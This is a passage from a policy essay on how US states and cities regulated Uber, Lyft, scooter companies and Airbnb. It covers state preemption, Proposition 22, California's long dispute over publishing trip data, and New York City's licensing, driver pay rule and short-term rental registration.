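Not all of these states took power away from their cities. The National Employment Law Project counted 41 that had preempted or overridden local rules. During the 2017 session, the Texas A&M researchers counted 39 states with a full set of rules and another six, then including Texas, that regulated only insurance. Some states also made exceptions for large cities. New York City, Philadelphia, Baltimore and Las Vegas kept special arrangements, and Vermont temporarily exempted Burlington, its largest city.

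In *Entrepreneurship and Regulatory Voids*, Deerfield and Elert (2023) measured how long each state took to legalise ride-hailing after it first arrived, often illegally. They found that states with lighter regulation in general legalised it sooner. The companies used much the same methods everywhere, so this suggests that their success also depended on how willing a state already was to accommodate new businesses. The finding does not show that light regulation itself sped up legalisation, because voters and politicians who prefer light regulation might have caused both.

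Party politics seems to have mattered less than one might expect. Most state bills on Uber won more than 70 percent support from both parties, according to data from Collier and colleagues reported in *Regulating Uber* (Thelen, 2018).

There is a reasonable case for state rules. Many trips cross city boundaries, and a driver who works in several suburbs would otherwise have to follow several sets of rules. State legislators may also be less beholden to local taxi owners. The Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets, cites Nassau County, New York, where taxi companies lobbied hard against their new competitors. But congestion and crowded kerbs are local problems, and preemption can leave a city unable to act on them and, as in San Francisco, without data.

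Other platforms also sought favourable state laws, with less success. The Information reported that Airbnb sought more permissive state laws in Florida and Tennessee after cities there had restricted it. State laws on home rentals have generally come more slowly than those on ride-hailing and left more to local governments. The scooter company Bird also sponsored state bills, but legislators eventually revised them to leave the main powers with cities.

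### Proposition 22

A 2019 California law made it much harder for businesses to treat their workers as independent contractors, who lack employee protections such as the minimum wage and unemployment insurance. Uber, Lyft and several delivery companies responded by going directly to voters with Proposition 22, a ballot measure that would keep their drivers as contractors and give them a smaller set of benefits.

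The companies spent about $200 million on the campaign, and in November 2020 about 59 percent of voters approved the measure. The measure also preempted local regulation of the services, according to Ballotpedia's *Ridesharing preemption conflicts between state and local governments*. The legislature can amend it only with a seven-eighths majority in each house, so changes that the companies oppose are very unlikely.

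Opponents challenged the measure in court. A trial judge ruled in 2021 that it violated the state constitution, but an appeal court reversed most of that ruling in 2023. The California Supreme Court upheld the measure in July 2024, rejecting the argument that it interfered with the legislature's power over workers' compensation.

Drivers got a guaranteed minimum of 120 percent of the minimum wage, a payment for mileage, partial healthcare subsidies and accident insurance. But the guarantee covers only "engaged" time, which excludes waiting for the next request. If the minimum wage is $15 an hour, the guarantee is $18 per engaged hour, so a driver engaged for 40 minutes of an hour is guaranteed $12 for that hour, before the mileage payment. As an employee, the same driver would be owed $15 if the waiting time counted as work.

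Waiting time matters, according to Hall, because drivers work more hours when Uber raises fares. Each driver then waits longer for a passenger, and hourly earnings stay about the same. He concludes that a minimum wage will raise earnings only if it covers all the time a driver is logged in. To afford that, companies would have to limit how many drivers can work at once.

Such limits would have a real downside for drivers. Hall cites an estimate that the median driver gains more than twice as much from flexible work as from a comparable job with fixed hours. The gain here is how much better off the work makes drivers than their next best option, not how much they earn. The estimate suggests that many drivers had good reason to want to remain contractors, as the companies claimed, but it doesn't show whether they had to give up being paid for waiting time in return.

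Drivers were a small minority of the voters. Most voters had used ride-hailing only as passengers, or not at all, and higher pay for drivers might have meant higher fares for passengers. The vote is therefore good evidence that the companies had public support, but weaker evidence that the terms were fair to drivers.

### Better and cheaper rides

A simpler explanation for the companies' success is that people supported ride-hailing because it was better than what they had before. Collier and colleagues, who are critical of how Uber treated its drivers, acknowledge that the company offered more cars, faster matching, lower prices, price estimates and route monitoring. If the public already wanted these services to be legal, the companies' campaigns may only have conveyed support that officials would have heard about anyway.

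Evidence from Washington, DC, partly supports this view. In Dissent's *When Uber Came to Town*, people describe the city's taxis as resistant to change, overregulated and racist. One policymaker told the researchers that Uber had been beating the city "in the court of public opinion" and had made officials look like dinosaurs. Uber encouraged that impression, but it could hardly have done so if residents had been happy with their taxis.

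Support for ride-hailing in New York State is harder to attribute to fear of losing a service. The Mercatus Center reports that an April 2017 poll by the Siena College Research Institute found at least 72 percent of respondents in favour in every region of the state. The state did not allow the services outside New York City until that summer, so many supporters had no local service to lose. However, Uber was campaigning in the state, and The Regulatory Review reports that the company spent more on lobbying there in 2017 than any other group.

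Economists have also estimated large benefits to passengers. Besides the UberX estimate in the first section, Hall cites a study estimating that ride-hailing in China was worth $13.25 billion more to passengers in 2024 than they paid for it. In an experiment in Egypt, researchers gave people discounts and used the results to estimate that halving the price of ride-hailing would be worth 6.1 percent of the country's GDP. By 2022 ride-hailing accounted for 0.4 percent of all trips by Americans, nearly eight times the share of taxis and limousines.

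The harms to other people are harder to establish. Estimates of how travel times changed after ride-hailing arrived range from a 4.5 percent fall to a 29 percent rise. The average effects on congestion and traffic deaths are close to zero and statistically insignificant, though one study with unusually detailed data found that ride-hailing reduced traffic deaths by 5.2 percent in the areas where it operated. Findings on car ownership are mixed, with some studies showing a rise, some a fall and some no change. Most of this research covers only the first few years, but people may take several years to decide whether to keep a car, and cities take decades to change around a new form of transport.

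On this evidence, the case for letting the services operate was strong, but popularity alone may not have made them legal. In Thelen's comparison of the United States with Germany and Sweden, German taxis were heavily regulated too, but Uber's service with unlicensed drivers did not survive in Germany. The national taxi association quickly took the dispute to the courts and administrative agencies, where it could emphasise that Uber was breaking the law. This stopped Uber from building up the large base of drivers and loyal passengers that it had used to pressure American cities.

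In Sweden, which had already deregulated its taxis, Uber gained a foothold, and some of the established taxi trade welcomed the competition. The dispute centred on tax. Taxi operators, unions and tax authorities argued that unpaid taxes threatened the welfare system, appealing to the public as taxpayers rather than passengers. Sweden eventually barred Uber's service with unlicensed drivers, but changed some taxi rules so that the company could continue with licensed ones.

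The simpler explanation could still hold if Germans and Swedes had less to gain from Uber because their public transport or taxis were better. Thelen doubts that public transport explains the difference, because New York City and Sweden also have good systems and Uber survived in both. Her comparison covers only three countries, so it cannot rule out every such cause. But it suggests that a company needs time to build up its users before officials act, and that the outcome depends partly on who speaks for the public and on which issues.

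The quality of the service also explains some parts of American law better than others. It is a good reason for a state to allow more cars and let passengers book them by phone, but a much weaker reason to exempt drivers from fingerprint checks in a city that had voted to require them.

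## Fights over trip data in California

Every ride booked through an app leaves a record of when and where it started and ended, how far the car travelled and what the passenger paid. It is easy to confuse whether the regulator receives these records, whether other public agencies can use them, whether anyone can download them, and whether they are accurate. California's regulator, the CPUC, began receiving them in 2014. More than a decade later, the companies are still fighting publication of the records. When San Francisco finally saw one year's reports, it could not work out from them how many trips had taken place.

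### Footnote 42

The California Public Utilities Commission's 2013 decision required each company to file annual reports as a condition of operating, listing its trips and covering safety incidents and its drivers' hours and mileage. In footnote 42, the commission told the companies to file these reports confidentially unless it later required public reports from other booked-car services as well, according to its *Decision Denying Appeal of Lyft, Inc.* (2022). The cities that had to manage the traffic therefore could not see the data.

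Even the regulator did not get everything it asked for. In January 2016 it held Uber's California subsidiary, Raiser-CA, in contempt for failing to meet the reporting requirements. That April it told the companies to submit plans for studying how their cars affected congestion, and how shared rides affected safety and the environment. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *TNCs 2020* (2023) found no record that any company had done so.

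In March 2020 the commission reversed the footnote for future reports. It reasoned that the industry had matured and had little viable competition left to protect, that public interest in the data had grown, and that its standards for granting confidentiality had become stricter. A company seeking confidentiality now had to file a motion 90 days before its report was due, identifying the information and the law that protected it and providing sworn evidence for its claim.

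That June, Uber and Lyft responded by asking to keep most of their reports confidential. A CPUC judge rejected most of the requests in December 2020 but allowed the companies to withhold drivers' names, exact coordinates and some details of assaults and legal settlements. Lyft appealed, and the commission ruled against it in May 2022 and again in February 2023.

### What San Francisco did without the reports

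San Francisco first got its trip data from the apps. Ride-hailing apps show passengers the free cars nearby, so the companies' servers send out those cars' positions. University researchers wrote software that repeatedly requested the positions from points across the city. If a car disappeared in one place and reappeared in another, it had probably carried a passenger between them. The researchers could not learn the fare or the number of passengers this way, and the city's estimate covered only trips that began and ended within San Francisco.

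The city's estimate of 170,000 weekday trips came from this data, which also showed where the traffic was. At peak times, ride-hailing accounted for 20 to 26 percent of vehicle trips in downtown and South of Market, but only 2 to 4 percent in the south and west of the city, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority. A citywide average would have been of little use for deciding which streets needed loading zones.

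Researchers later used data collected in this way to study bus ridership in San Francisco. Between 2010 and 2015 the city's population grew by 7.5 percent, jobs by almost 25 percent and the distance its buses covered by 11 percent, but weekday bus ridership rose by only 0.3 percent. The researchers divided the city into 981 zones and the day into four periods, then compared the change in ridership in each zone and period with the amount of ride-hailing, adjusting for housing, jobs and bus service. They estimated that ride-hailing had reduced bus ridership by about 10 percent, and a separate analysis of monthly totals supported the result. They found no statistically significant effect on light rail.

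Many earlier studies measured Uber's presence only by the date it entered a metropolitan area, which may help explain why their results varied so widely. The San Francisco comparison was possible only with trip data. Its estimate could still be wrong if something the researchers did not measure reduced bus use in the same places and at the same hours.

San Francisco also tried to get the official reports through the courts. After the SFMTA complained about illegal parking, congestion and safety hazards, the city attorney opened an investigation and subpoenaed Uber's annual reports from 2013 to 2017 and the raw data behind them. The investigation also covered access for disabled passengers, drivers' pay, and media reports that Uber's incentives led people to drive 200 miles or more to the city before starting a long shift.

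Uber refused, arguing that the matter belonged first to the CPUC. In 2019 a state appeal court upheld an order to produce the reports, according to Justia's summary of *City and County of San Francisco v. Uber Technologies, Inc.* The court held that the subpoenas were within the city attorney's powers and that the CPUC's authority over ride-hailing was no reason to delay them. The ruling helped a city attorney who suspected violations of the law, but it gave transport planners no regular supply of data and left the reports closed to the public.

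San Francisco told the CPUC that, because of footnote 42, the County Transportation Authority had spent hundreds of hours of professional staff time and tens of thousands of dollars finding substitutes for the missing data. The lack of data also made it harder to collect a tax on ride-hailing trips that the city's voters approved in 2019. The revenue was highly irregular, and the Authority wanted to check the payments against the fares in the companies' reports, but the fares had been redacted.

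### Reports that did not add up

The Authority received public versions of the 2020 reports in February 2022. They covered September 2019 to August 2020, so the newest trips were already about eighteen months old. When it compared different parts of the reports with each other, the totals disagreed:

| Company | Completed trips, from the list of individual trips | Completed trips, from totals by zip code | Difference |
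|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | 157.2 million | 166.5 million | 6% |
| Lyft | 61.1 million | 110.8 million | 81% |

Part of Uber's discrepancy may be due to its list of trips having no entries for the first two weeks of March 2020, just before California's lockdowns. Spread over those two weeks, the missing 9.3 million trips would average about 664,000 a day, which is plausible for a period before the pandemic had cut travel. Lyft's gap is harder to explain. The instructions did not make clear whether zip code totals should count requests or passengers, but Lyft's figures also implied that it had accepted every request across large parts of the state.

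The safety figures were also hard to compare. Lyft reported 30 times as many assaults and harassments per trip as Uber. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority suspected that the companies classified incidents differently, since the CPUC had provided examples rather than definitions for several kinds of data. If so, a company that recorded complaints carefully would look more dangerous than one that did not. The CPUC adopted standard definitions for sexual assault and harassment in June 2022, after a separate dispute with Uber over assault data led to a fine.

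Redaction accounted for some of the missing information. The CPUC's staff prepared the public versions of the reports. Uber's contained almost everything the commission had ruled public, but Lyft's contained only 36 percent of it. The Authority could not tell whether Lyft had left the rest out of its original filing or the staff had removed it, perhaps because Lyft's appeal was pending. The 2021 reports, which the commission posted in October 2022, contained only 28 percent of the required public data for Uber and 30 percent for Lyft.

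The 2021 totals that remained visible agreed much more closely. Uber's two counts of completed trips matched exactly, and Lyft's differed by 0.004 percent. The Authority's criticisms cannot explain the improvement because it had not yet published them, but the companies knew by then that outsiders might read their reports.

The 2020 reports also raise doubts about how closely the commission was reading them. They contained 1.3 million instances of a driver working more than ten hours in a day. California law generally forbids this for passenger transport unless the driver has had eight hours off. The Authority could not confirm that any of these instances broke the law, and the true number of violations could be higher because some people drive for both companies. The Authority found no public enforcement action on the subject.

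### The trade-secret claim

Under California law, information is a trade secret if it has economic value because others do not know it and its owner has made reasonable efforts to keep it secret. The CPUC's judge held in 2020 that trip data did not qualify, because it gave general information about times and places that anyone could estimate with computer models and did not reveal a company's plans or pricing methods. The commission agreed in 2022, finding that Lyft had shown neither such value nor reasonable efforts at secrecy.

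In August 2025 the commission reversed its position and accepted that the data was a trade secret, in its *Decision Resolving Pending Transportation Network Company Claims of Confidentiality* (2025). Uber, Lyft and two smaller companies had supplied more evidence for their 2021 to 2024 reports. Lyft had described how it restricted access to the data and had named businesses that sell information about people's movements. To show that the data was valuable, it had also quoted San Francisco's argument for disclosure, which explained how much staff time the data would save.

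The commission nevertheless ordered publication, because it thought secrecy would harm the public more than disclosure would harm the companies. Officials could use the data to check whether the services were safe, whether poor neighbourhoods and disabled passengers got equal treatment, and how much traffic the cars caused. The commission recalled that in 2013 Lyft had asked for room to grow, saying services like its own could reduce congestion and greenhouse gases. Cities could hardly test that claim without knowing where the cars went.

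Lyft also argued that publication would take its property without compensation, in violation of the Fifth Amendment, and that the demand for data was an unreasonable search under the Fourth. The commission answered that Lyft had no reasonable expectation of confidentiality, and that the Fourth Amendment does not govern whether an agency may release records a company has submitted to it. The point about confidentiality is weakest for the reports from 2014 to 2019, because a footnote had required Lyft to file them confidentially, although it left room for a change of policy.

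The 2025 decision set out in detail what the public would see:

- **To be published:** the times of the request, its acceptance, the pick-up and the drop-off, each rounded to the nearest half hour; the zip codes, census tracts and census blocks where trips began and ended; the total fare; the make, model and year of the car; and the miles driven while waiting for a request, on the way to the passenger and with the passenger aboard.
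- **May be withheld:** exact coordinates; drivers' names, licence numbers and pay; vehicle and ride identification numbers; descriptions of alleged sexual assaults; and the amounts insurers paid after accidents.

A city could use the mileage to see how far cars drive empty, and San Francisco could use the fares to check its tax receipts. Both uses depend on the companies filling in the fields correctly.

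### Could someone identify a passenger?

The public reports would contain no passenger names or account numbers, so nobody could simply look up all the trips one person had taken. Lyft objected that even a single trip could reveal where someone had gone. If someone knew when their spouse left home in a Lyft, and only one trip left that area in that half hour, they could use the public record to find roughly where it went, which might be a clinic, a political rally or a lover's neighbourhood.

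Jan Whittington and Feiyang Sun, two academics working for Lyft, used confidential access to its trip records to count the trips with a unique combination of pick-up area, drop-off area and pick-up time. With census blocks and times to the second, almost every trip was unique. With times rounded to 15 minutes, the share ranged from 69 to 98 percent, depending on which fields they combined. In an older set of trips, 64 percent were unique at that interval even when locations were given only by zip code.

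The commission replied that a trip can be unique without identifying the passenger, because an outsider still needs other information to connect it to a name. The studies that companies cited had mostly used more revealing data, such as phone records or the exact coordinates in a set of New York taxi trips. This fairly answers Whittington and Sun's claim that a unique trip is automatically re-identifiable, but it doesn't answer the example of the spouse, who already knows whose trip it was and wants only the destination.

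The commission's other evidence came from Chicago, which has published trips by census tract, with times rounded to 15 minutes. No one had told the commission of any privacy breach there, and California planned to use half-hour intervals. But people who use public data to spy on a partner have little reason to report it. California also planned to publish census blocks, which are smaller than tracts. The commission added them after the San Francisco County Transportation Authority pointed out an inconsistency in the commission's earlier rulings. Lyft noted that some blocks have as few as five residents. The commission had reassured the companies that nobody could tell from a zip code whether a passenger was visiting a sensitive place, but that is much less true of a block.

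Rounding the time also does little to hide individual trips in areas with few rides. Nomad, one of the smaller companies, examined its trips from April and May 2022 and found that 41 percent were the only trip to leave their census tract that day. Such a trip would stand out even if the report gave only the date.

Uber had proposed k-anonymity, a method that deals with this problem directly. A record is released only if it looks the same as at least a chosen number of others, and Uber suggested groups of at least 11 trips with the same date, time period and location. Downtown trips would easily meet that minimum. Trips from remote or poorly served areas often would not, so they would disappear from the public data or be reported for larger areas, making it harder to check whether those areas were getting fair service. The commission preferred its fixed half-hour rule.

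### Scooter data in Los Angeles

Los Angeles faced a stronger version of the privacy objection because the city itself collected precise trip data. To get a permit to rent out electric scooters and bicycles, companies had to report data through the Mobility Data Specification, a technical standard developed by the city's Department of Transportation (LADOT). LADOT learned where each trip started and ended in close to real time, and it also received the route. It wanted the data to manage the streets, for example by checking how many vehicles a company had put out and where riders left them. The data did not include riders' names.

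Jump, Uber's bicycle and scooter company, refused to supply real-time data. The city moved to suspend its permit in late 2019, and in March 2020 Jump sued in federal court, claiming that the requirement was an unconstitutional search. Uber soon transferred Jump to Lime, a competitor, and the case ended without a ruling on that claim.

The next lawsuit came from riders, who did not share Uber's commercial interest in keeping data from regulators. In June 2020 Justin Sanchez, who used scooters in Los Angeles, sued with lawyers from two civil liberties groups, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation. He argued that a scooter's location is also its rider's location. A trip from a house to a therapist's office reveals a good deal about whoever lives in the house, and a city that stores every such trip can search them later for purposes unrelated to parking.

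The Fourth Amendment protects people from unreasonable searches, so the first issue was whether collecting this data counted as a search. Sanchez relied on *Carpenter v. United States*, a 2018 Supreme Court decision that police generally need a warrant to obtain a long record of a phone's movements. The Court reasoned that nearly everyone carries a phone, that it reveals its owner's movements day and night, and that nobody meaningfully chooses to share this information with the phone company.

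In *Sanchez v. Los Angeles Department of Transportation* (2022), the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit ruled for the city. It assumed for the sake of argument that someone could combine the data with other information to identify riders, but held that Sanchez had no reasonable expectation of privacy in it, for two main reasons. First, a person who rents a scooter through an app knows that the company tracks it and chooses to share its location in order to ride. American courts have long held that people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a third party. Second, scooters pass from one rider to the next, so their location data, unlike a phone's, is not a continuous record of one person's movements. Sanchez also sued under a California law on electronic privacy, but the court held that the law did not allow him to bring such a case.

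The reason about choice is the weaker of the two, because a rider who lets a company locate its scooter has not obviously agreed to let the city keep the record. The reason about separate trips also applies to ride-hailing data without passenger identifiers, but it does little to reassure a rider who is worried about a single sensitive trip.

Because the court found that no search had occurred, Los Angeles did not have to show that it needed precise, real-time data. A city may need to know immediately that a scooter is blocking a pavement, but it can plan a bus route with months-old data covering whole neighbourhoods. It is reasonable to ask whether Los Angeles collected more than it needed, but the ruling left that judgement to the city.

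The CPUC and Los Angeles disputes also carry different risks. In Los Angeles, the worry was what officials might do with detailed records, while in the CPUC's proceeding it was what anyone might do with less detailed ones. Giving city planners the full ride-hailing data under a duty of confidentiality would have met many of San Francisco's needs without letting a curious spouse look up a passenger's trips. But it would not have helped independent researchers, or residents who wanted to check the regulator's work.

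### The 2025 decision on hold

The August 2025 decision closed the proceeding that the California Public Utilities Commission had opened in December 2012 and required the companies to stop filing the same confidentiality motions every year. Lyft asked for a rehearing in September, and in October the commission's *Order Granting a Partial Stay of Decision 25-08-035* (2025) suspended the decision for reports from 2021 onwards. The reports from 2014 to 2020 still had to be made public. Uber asked for more time to prepare them, and the *Assigned Commissioner's Ruling Clarifying Transportation Network Companies' Compliance Duties* (2026) confirmed a deadline of 31 March 2026 for all of them.

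In July 2026 the California Public Utilities Commission accepted Lyft's main legal argument. Its *Order Granting Limited Rehearing of Decision 25-08-035* (2026) explained that the 2025 decision had combined two tests that cannot apply to the same record. California's public records law lets an agency weigh the public interest in disclosure against the public interest in secrecy, but only if no specific exemption covers the record. The commission had found that the trip data was a trade secret, so a specific exemption applied and the commission could order disclosure only if secrecy would conceal fraud or "otherwise work injustice".

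That makes publication harder to justify, because anyone who wants the data released must make a "particularized showing" that it is relevant and necessary to a material issue. General usefulness is not enough. The test comes from lawsuits in which one side needs a particular secret to prove its case. It is unclear how the commission will adapt it to a request from someone with no case to prove, such as a planner who wants to know how many cars enter a neighbourhood at rush hour.

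The commission will also reconsider privacy in the reopened proceeding. In 2025 it looked at the data after rounding and redaction and concluded that no protected privacy interest was at stake. It now says it should first have asked whether the trip data involves such an interest, and only then whether rounding the times protects that interest well enough.

| Event | Date | Time since the September 2013 rule |
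|---|---|---|
| The commission ends the presumption of confidentiality | March 2020 | 6 years 6 months |
| San Francisco receives the redacted 2020 reports | February 2022 | 8 years 5 months |
| The commission orders the release of the 2014–2019 reports | December 2023 | 10 years 3 months |
| The commission orders the release of the 2021–2024 reports | August 2025 | 11 years 11 months |
| Extended deadline for public versions of the 2014–2020 reports | March 2026 | 12 years 6 months |
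| The commission grants a rehearing on the 2021–2024 reports | July 2026 | 12 years 10 months |

The companies caused much of the delay after 2020 with their motions and appeals. They had little reason to hurry, because disputed data generally stayed confidential while the commission considered their claims. But the first six and a half years of delay, about half of the total, resulted from the commission's own footnote. If the commission had made the reports public by default in 2013, when the companies still needed its permission to operate legally, they would have been in a weaker position to refuse.

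Little of the data seems to have been published. A copy of the California Public Utilities Commission's *TNC Data Portal* saved in August 2026 listed only the redacted 2021 reports and gave March 2024 as its last update. That copy comes from the commission's training website and may lag behind the live page, so it does not prove that the companies missed the March 2026 deadline.

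## Where public bodies kept or regained control

New York City licenses every business that takes bookings for hired cars and sends out the drivers. City rules call such a business a base, and Uber ran six by the end of 2014. The city's Taxi and Limousine Commission (TLC) could therefore demand Uber's trip records and suspend its licences if it refused, a power San Francisco lacked.

In January 2015 a city tribunal found that five of Uber's six New York bases had failed to hand over electronic trip records for April to September 2014. The city suspended all five until they supplied the records and each paid a $200 fine, according to TIME's *All But 1 of Uber's NYC Bases Suspended*.

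Uber's service continued, as the company had said it would. The suspensions applied to bases, not to drivers or cars, and New York let one licensed base dispatch cars affiliated with another, so Uber could send its trips through its sixth base. The city still got the records. Later in 2015, it released data on about 4.5 million Uber pick-ups from those six months to the news site FiveThirtyEight, which had filed a freedom-of-information request.

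### What changed between 2015 and 2018

In August 2018, New York's city council voted 39 to 6 to stop issuing most new for-hire vehicle licences for a year. Uber had defeated the mayor's first proposal for a cap three years earlier, and had since become far more popular. The four largest app companies carried about 42 million trips in 2015 and nearly 159 million in 2017. That the cap passed despite this growth suggests that popularity alone does not protect a company from regulation.

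*3 Years Ago, Uber Beat Back a Cap on Vehicles. What's Changed?*, a New York Times report carried by WRAL, describes how the politics had shifted since Uber defeated a proposed cap in 2015. The number of for-hire vehicles had grown from 63,000 to more than 100,000, and the transit authority partly blamed them for falling subway ridership. At least six taxi drivers had killed themselves within several months, and friends and relatives linked the deaths to the difficulty of earning a living. Uber had been through public scandals and had a new chief executive. Governor Andrew Cuomo, who had spoken against the 2015 cap, did not oppose the new one. Rather than attack the mayor again, Uber recruited civil rights leaders to argue that a cap would hurt minority residents outside Manhattan, a concern that several council members shared.

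The 2018 proposal was also less disruptive for passengers. The council speaker, Corey Johnson, stressed that the number of cars on the road would not fall, so no one would lose a service they already used.

Drivers had their own reasons to support the cap. Uber had mobilised them against a cap in 2015, but by 2018 a cap would protect those already working from new competitors, much as the limit on medallions had protected taxi owners. It also came with a promise of minimum pay. The drivers' union NYTWA (2018) traces the pay rule to protests it began in 2015, when Uber cut its rates. So much had changed at once that nobody can say what decided the vote, but Uber could no longer claim to speak for both its passengers and its drivers.

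### A licence for the whole company

New York City's 2018 laws created a licence for any service that dispatches 10,000 or more trips a day in the city. The licence costs $190,000 a year. The Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Notice of Promulgation* (2018) lists what an applicant must supply, including a business plan, an analysis of the service's effect on traffic and public transport, and every deduction it plans to make from drivers' pay. The company must then provide detailed trip and revenue data for as long as it operates.

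The licence rules fix two weaknesses from 2015. All bases that share a brand now count as one service, so a company can no longer escape a suspension by moving its trips to another base. The penalty for operating without the licence is $10,000 a day, whereas the earlier penalty for failing to hand over six months of records was $200 per base.

### How the data made a pay rule possible

New York City's Taxi and Limousine Commission (TLC) had long held broad powers. Parrott (2019), in *Regulating the pay of independent contractor app-dispatched FHV drivers*, notes that the city's charter already let it regulate drivers' earnings and require data from companies. But it needed evidence, so after hearing testimony in 2017 that pay was falling, it commissioned two economists, James Parrott and Michael Reich, and gave them earnings data from the four largest companies.

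*An Earnings Standard for New York City's App-Based Drivers* (Parrott and Reich, 2018) became the basis of the pay rule. A second *Notice of Promulgation* (2018), which the TLC adopted on the same day as the licence rules, summarises the findings. Median hourly earnings before expenses had dropped from $25.78 in September 2016 to $22.90 in October 2017. After expenses, 85 percent of the drivers earned less than $17.22 an hour, which the TLC treated as equal to a $15 minimum wage because contractors pay extra payroll tax and get no paid leave.

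The rule sets a minimum payment for each trip:

minimum pay = ($0.631 × miles + $0.287 × minutes) ÷ utilisation rate

The mileage rate covers the car, and the rate per minute pays the driver. The formula pays for waiting by dividing by the utilisation rate, which is the share of drivers' working time that they spend with a passenger. At $0.287 a minute, a full hour comes to $17.22. At the starting utilisation rate of 58 percent, a driver has a passenger for only about 35 minutes of that hour, but dividing by 0.58 raises the rate to about 49 cents for each of those minutes, which again adds up to $17.22. California's Proposition 22 guarantee, by contrast, excludes waiting time.

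For a trip of 7.5 miles and 30 minutes, the formula gives $23.00 at 58 percent utilisation and $19.06 at 70 percent. A company that kept its drivers busier could pay less per trip. The TLC meant to calculate a separate rate for each company but used one for the whole industry.

San Francisco's estimates did not cover fares or pay, so they could not have supported such a rule. Even New York's starting rate of 58 percent came from limited samples that the companies supplied before full reporting began in 2019. With better data, the TLC later put the figure at 53.3 percent.

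### What happened to pay, fares and waiting times

The rule took effect in February 2019. Koustas, Parrott and Reich (2020), in *New York City's Gig Driver Pay Standard*, used the TLC's records of almost 500 million trips to compare the months before and after. Two of the three had written the study behind the rule, so they had a stake in the findings, but they could check what companies had paid on individual trips. Before the rule, about half of trips paid less than the new minimum. In its first month, 96 percent of trips met the standard, and over the rest of 2019, 99 percent did.

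Drivers' average pay before expenses rose by $2.48 an hour, or nearly 9 percent, from $28.27 in June 2018 to $30.75 in June 2019. The TLC had predicted a larger gain, averaging $5.32 an hour after expenses for about 77,000 drivers. The two figures are not strictly comparable because the prediction was based on earlier data.

Base fares rose 5.9 percent over the same year, and the average wait for a car fell from 5.8 minutes to 4.8. Koustas and colleagues found that fares rose only slightly more than in Chicago, which had no pay rule. They warn that their results combine the effects of several policies, because the vehicle cap was already in force and a $2.75 state congestion charge on trips in much of Manhattan began the day after the pay rule.

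Over the last three quarters of 2019, trips by all the app companies in the city were 5.9 percent higher than a year earlier, compared with rises of 3.6 percent in Chicago and 8.3 percent in Seattle. Critics had expected passengers to leave, and the Goldwater Institute, which opposes such regulation, pointed out that Uber trips in the city fell 8 percent between March and May 2019. But March is a poor starting point, because fares were unusually low in the weeks before Uber and Lyft filed to go public.

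### The cost to drivers

People who wanted to start driving lost the most. By April 2019 both Uber and Lyft had stopped accepting new drivers in the city, which Streetsblog NYC's *Paying Uber and Lyft Drivers More Benefits Everyone* (2019) reported with approval because fewer empty cars meant less congestion. The TLC had wanted companies to limit hiring in this way. But the companies then began blocking existing drivers from logging in at quiet times, which the TLC had not wanted. Drivers called these blocks lockouts.

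In 2024 the companies resumed hiring and again locked out idle drivers, which raised measured utilisation without giving anyone more work. The pay formula gave them a strong reason to use lockouts. Under the rules then in force, the TLC applied a utilisation rate of 58 percent as long as the industry's actual rate stayed at 53 percent or above. If the actual rate fell below 53 percent, the TLC would use that rate instead, and minimum pay per trip would rise by more than 9 percent.

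The New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Notice of Promulgation* (2025) removed that threshold and fixed the rates until the TLC makes a new rule. A company must now give drivers 72 hours' notice before blocking them for a day, and must generally keep access open for 16 hours once it lets a driver log in. It must also report why each car became unavailable, and "supply management" is one of the listed reasons. The TLC voted for the changes in June 2025, and the lockout rules were due to start on 1 August, according to amNewYork. The city could identify and correct the problem because it had years of detailed records.

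The cap also had drawbacks. In 2025 the TLC was still refusing most new vehicle licences, except those for wheelchair-accessible cars. It acknowledged that the limit had expanded the market for short-term rentals. It estimated that a driver who rents a petrol car spends $1.03 a mile, compared with 75 cents for one who owns it. About 30 percent of cars were rented. Some of what drivers gained from scarcity therefore goes to whoever holds the vehicle licence, as it did with taxi medallions.

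Lyft has said that the rules shut ten thousand New Yorkers out of its platform and raised prices by 25 percent, according to The Rideshare Guy's *New Study Finds Uber and Lyft Could Pay Drivers More*. Koustas and colleagues measured a much smaller fare increase in 2019. Lyft's complaint about access has better support. In a computer simulation, *Regulating Ride-Sourcing Markets* (2025) found that lockouts under a minimum wage raised earnings for the drivers who kept working, but many others lost their jobs and service got worse.

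*Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies* (2026) studies a change that Lyft made itself and finds that it benefited drivers, passengers and Lyft. The paper suggests that earnings floors set by companies could replace legal ones. But a company can withdraw a voluntary floor that stops being profitable.

### Airbnb in New York

The city had no comparable licence to use against Airbnb. Since 2011 state law had prohibited most rentals of whole apartments for less than 30 days in buildings with three or more homes. Authority was therefore clear, but inspectors could not tell from the street which apartments were being rented illegally. The state's attorney general subpoenaed Airbnb's records and reported in 2014 that 72 percent of the private short-term rentals examined appeared to break the law. That single investigation did not give inspectors a continuing supply of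 addresses.

In 2018 the city passed a law requiring booking sites to report every month who their hosts were, where the homes were, how many nights they had been rented and how much money had been paid. Airbnb and its competitor HomeAway sued. On 3 January 2019, a month before the law was due to take effect, federal judge Paul Engelmayer issued an injunction against it. He held that the companies had a privacy interest in their own business records and that collecting them in bulk, with no suspicion about any particular host, probably violated the Fourth Amendment.

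The city and Airbnb settled in June 2020. The city narrowed the law to require only quarterly reports and to exempt listings booked for fewer than five nights a quarter, and Airbnb dropped its lawsuit. Reporting began in 2021 and gave the city addresses, but its inspectors still had to investigate homes one by one.

A registration law adopted in January 2022 shifted that work to the booking sites. Hosts must register with the city, and sites must check the registration before processing a booking for a short stay. To qualify, hosts must live in the home, be there during the stay and take no more than two guests. A state judge dismissed Airbnb's challenge in August 2023, and the city began enforcing the law on 5 September.

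Short-term listings fell from about 22,000 in August 2023 to little more than 3,000 at the start of October, according to Inside Airbnb, a project that tracks the site. Many hosts switched to stays of 30 days or longer, which need no registration, so the fall does not mean that 19,000 homes returned to the ordinary rental market.

Rents did not visibly fall either. Airbnb pointed out a year later that both rents and hotel prices had kept rising. This is weak evidence that the law had no effect, since rents might otherwise have risen faster. New York has about 3.7 million homes, so even if all 19,000 had gone to permanent residents, the housing stock would have grown by only half a percent. But only about 33,000 rental homes were vacant and available in 2023, so the extra homes could have mattered to people looking for one. The law's harms are easier to identify. Hosts lost income, and visitors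 lost cheaper rooms, particularly in neighbourhoods with few hotels.

### Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands

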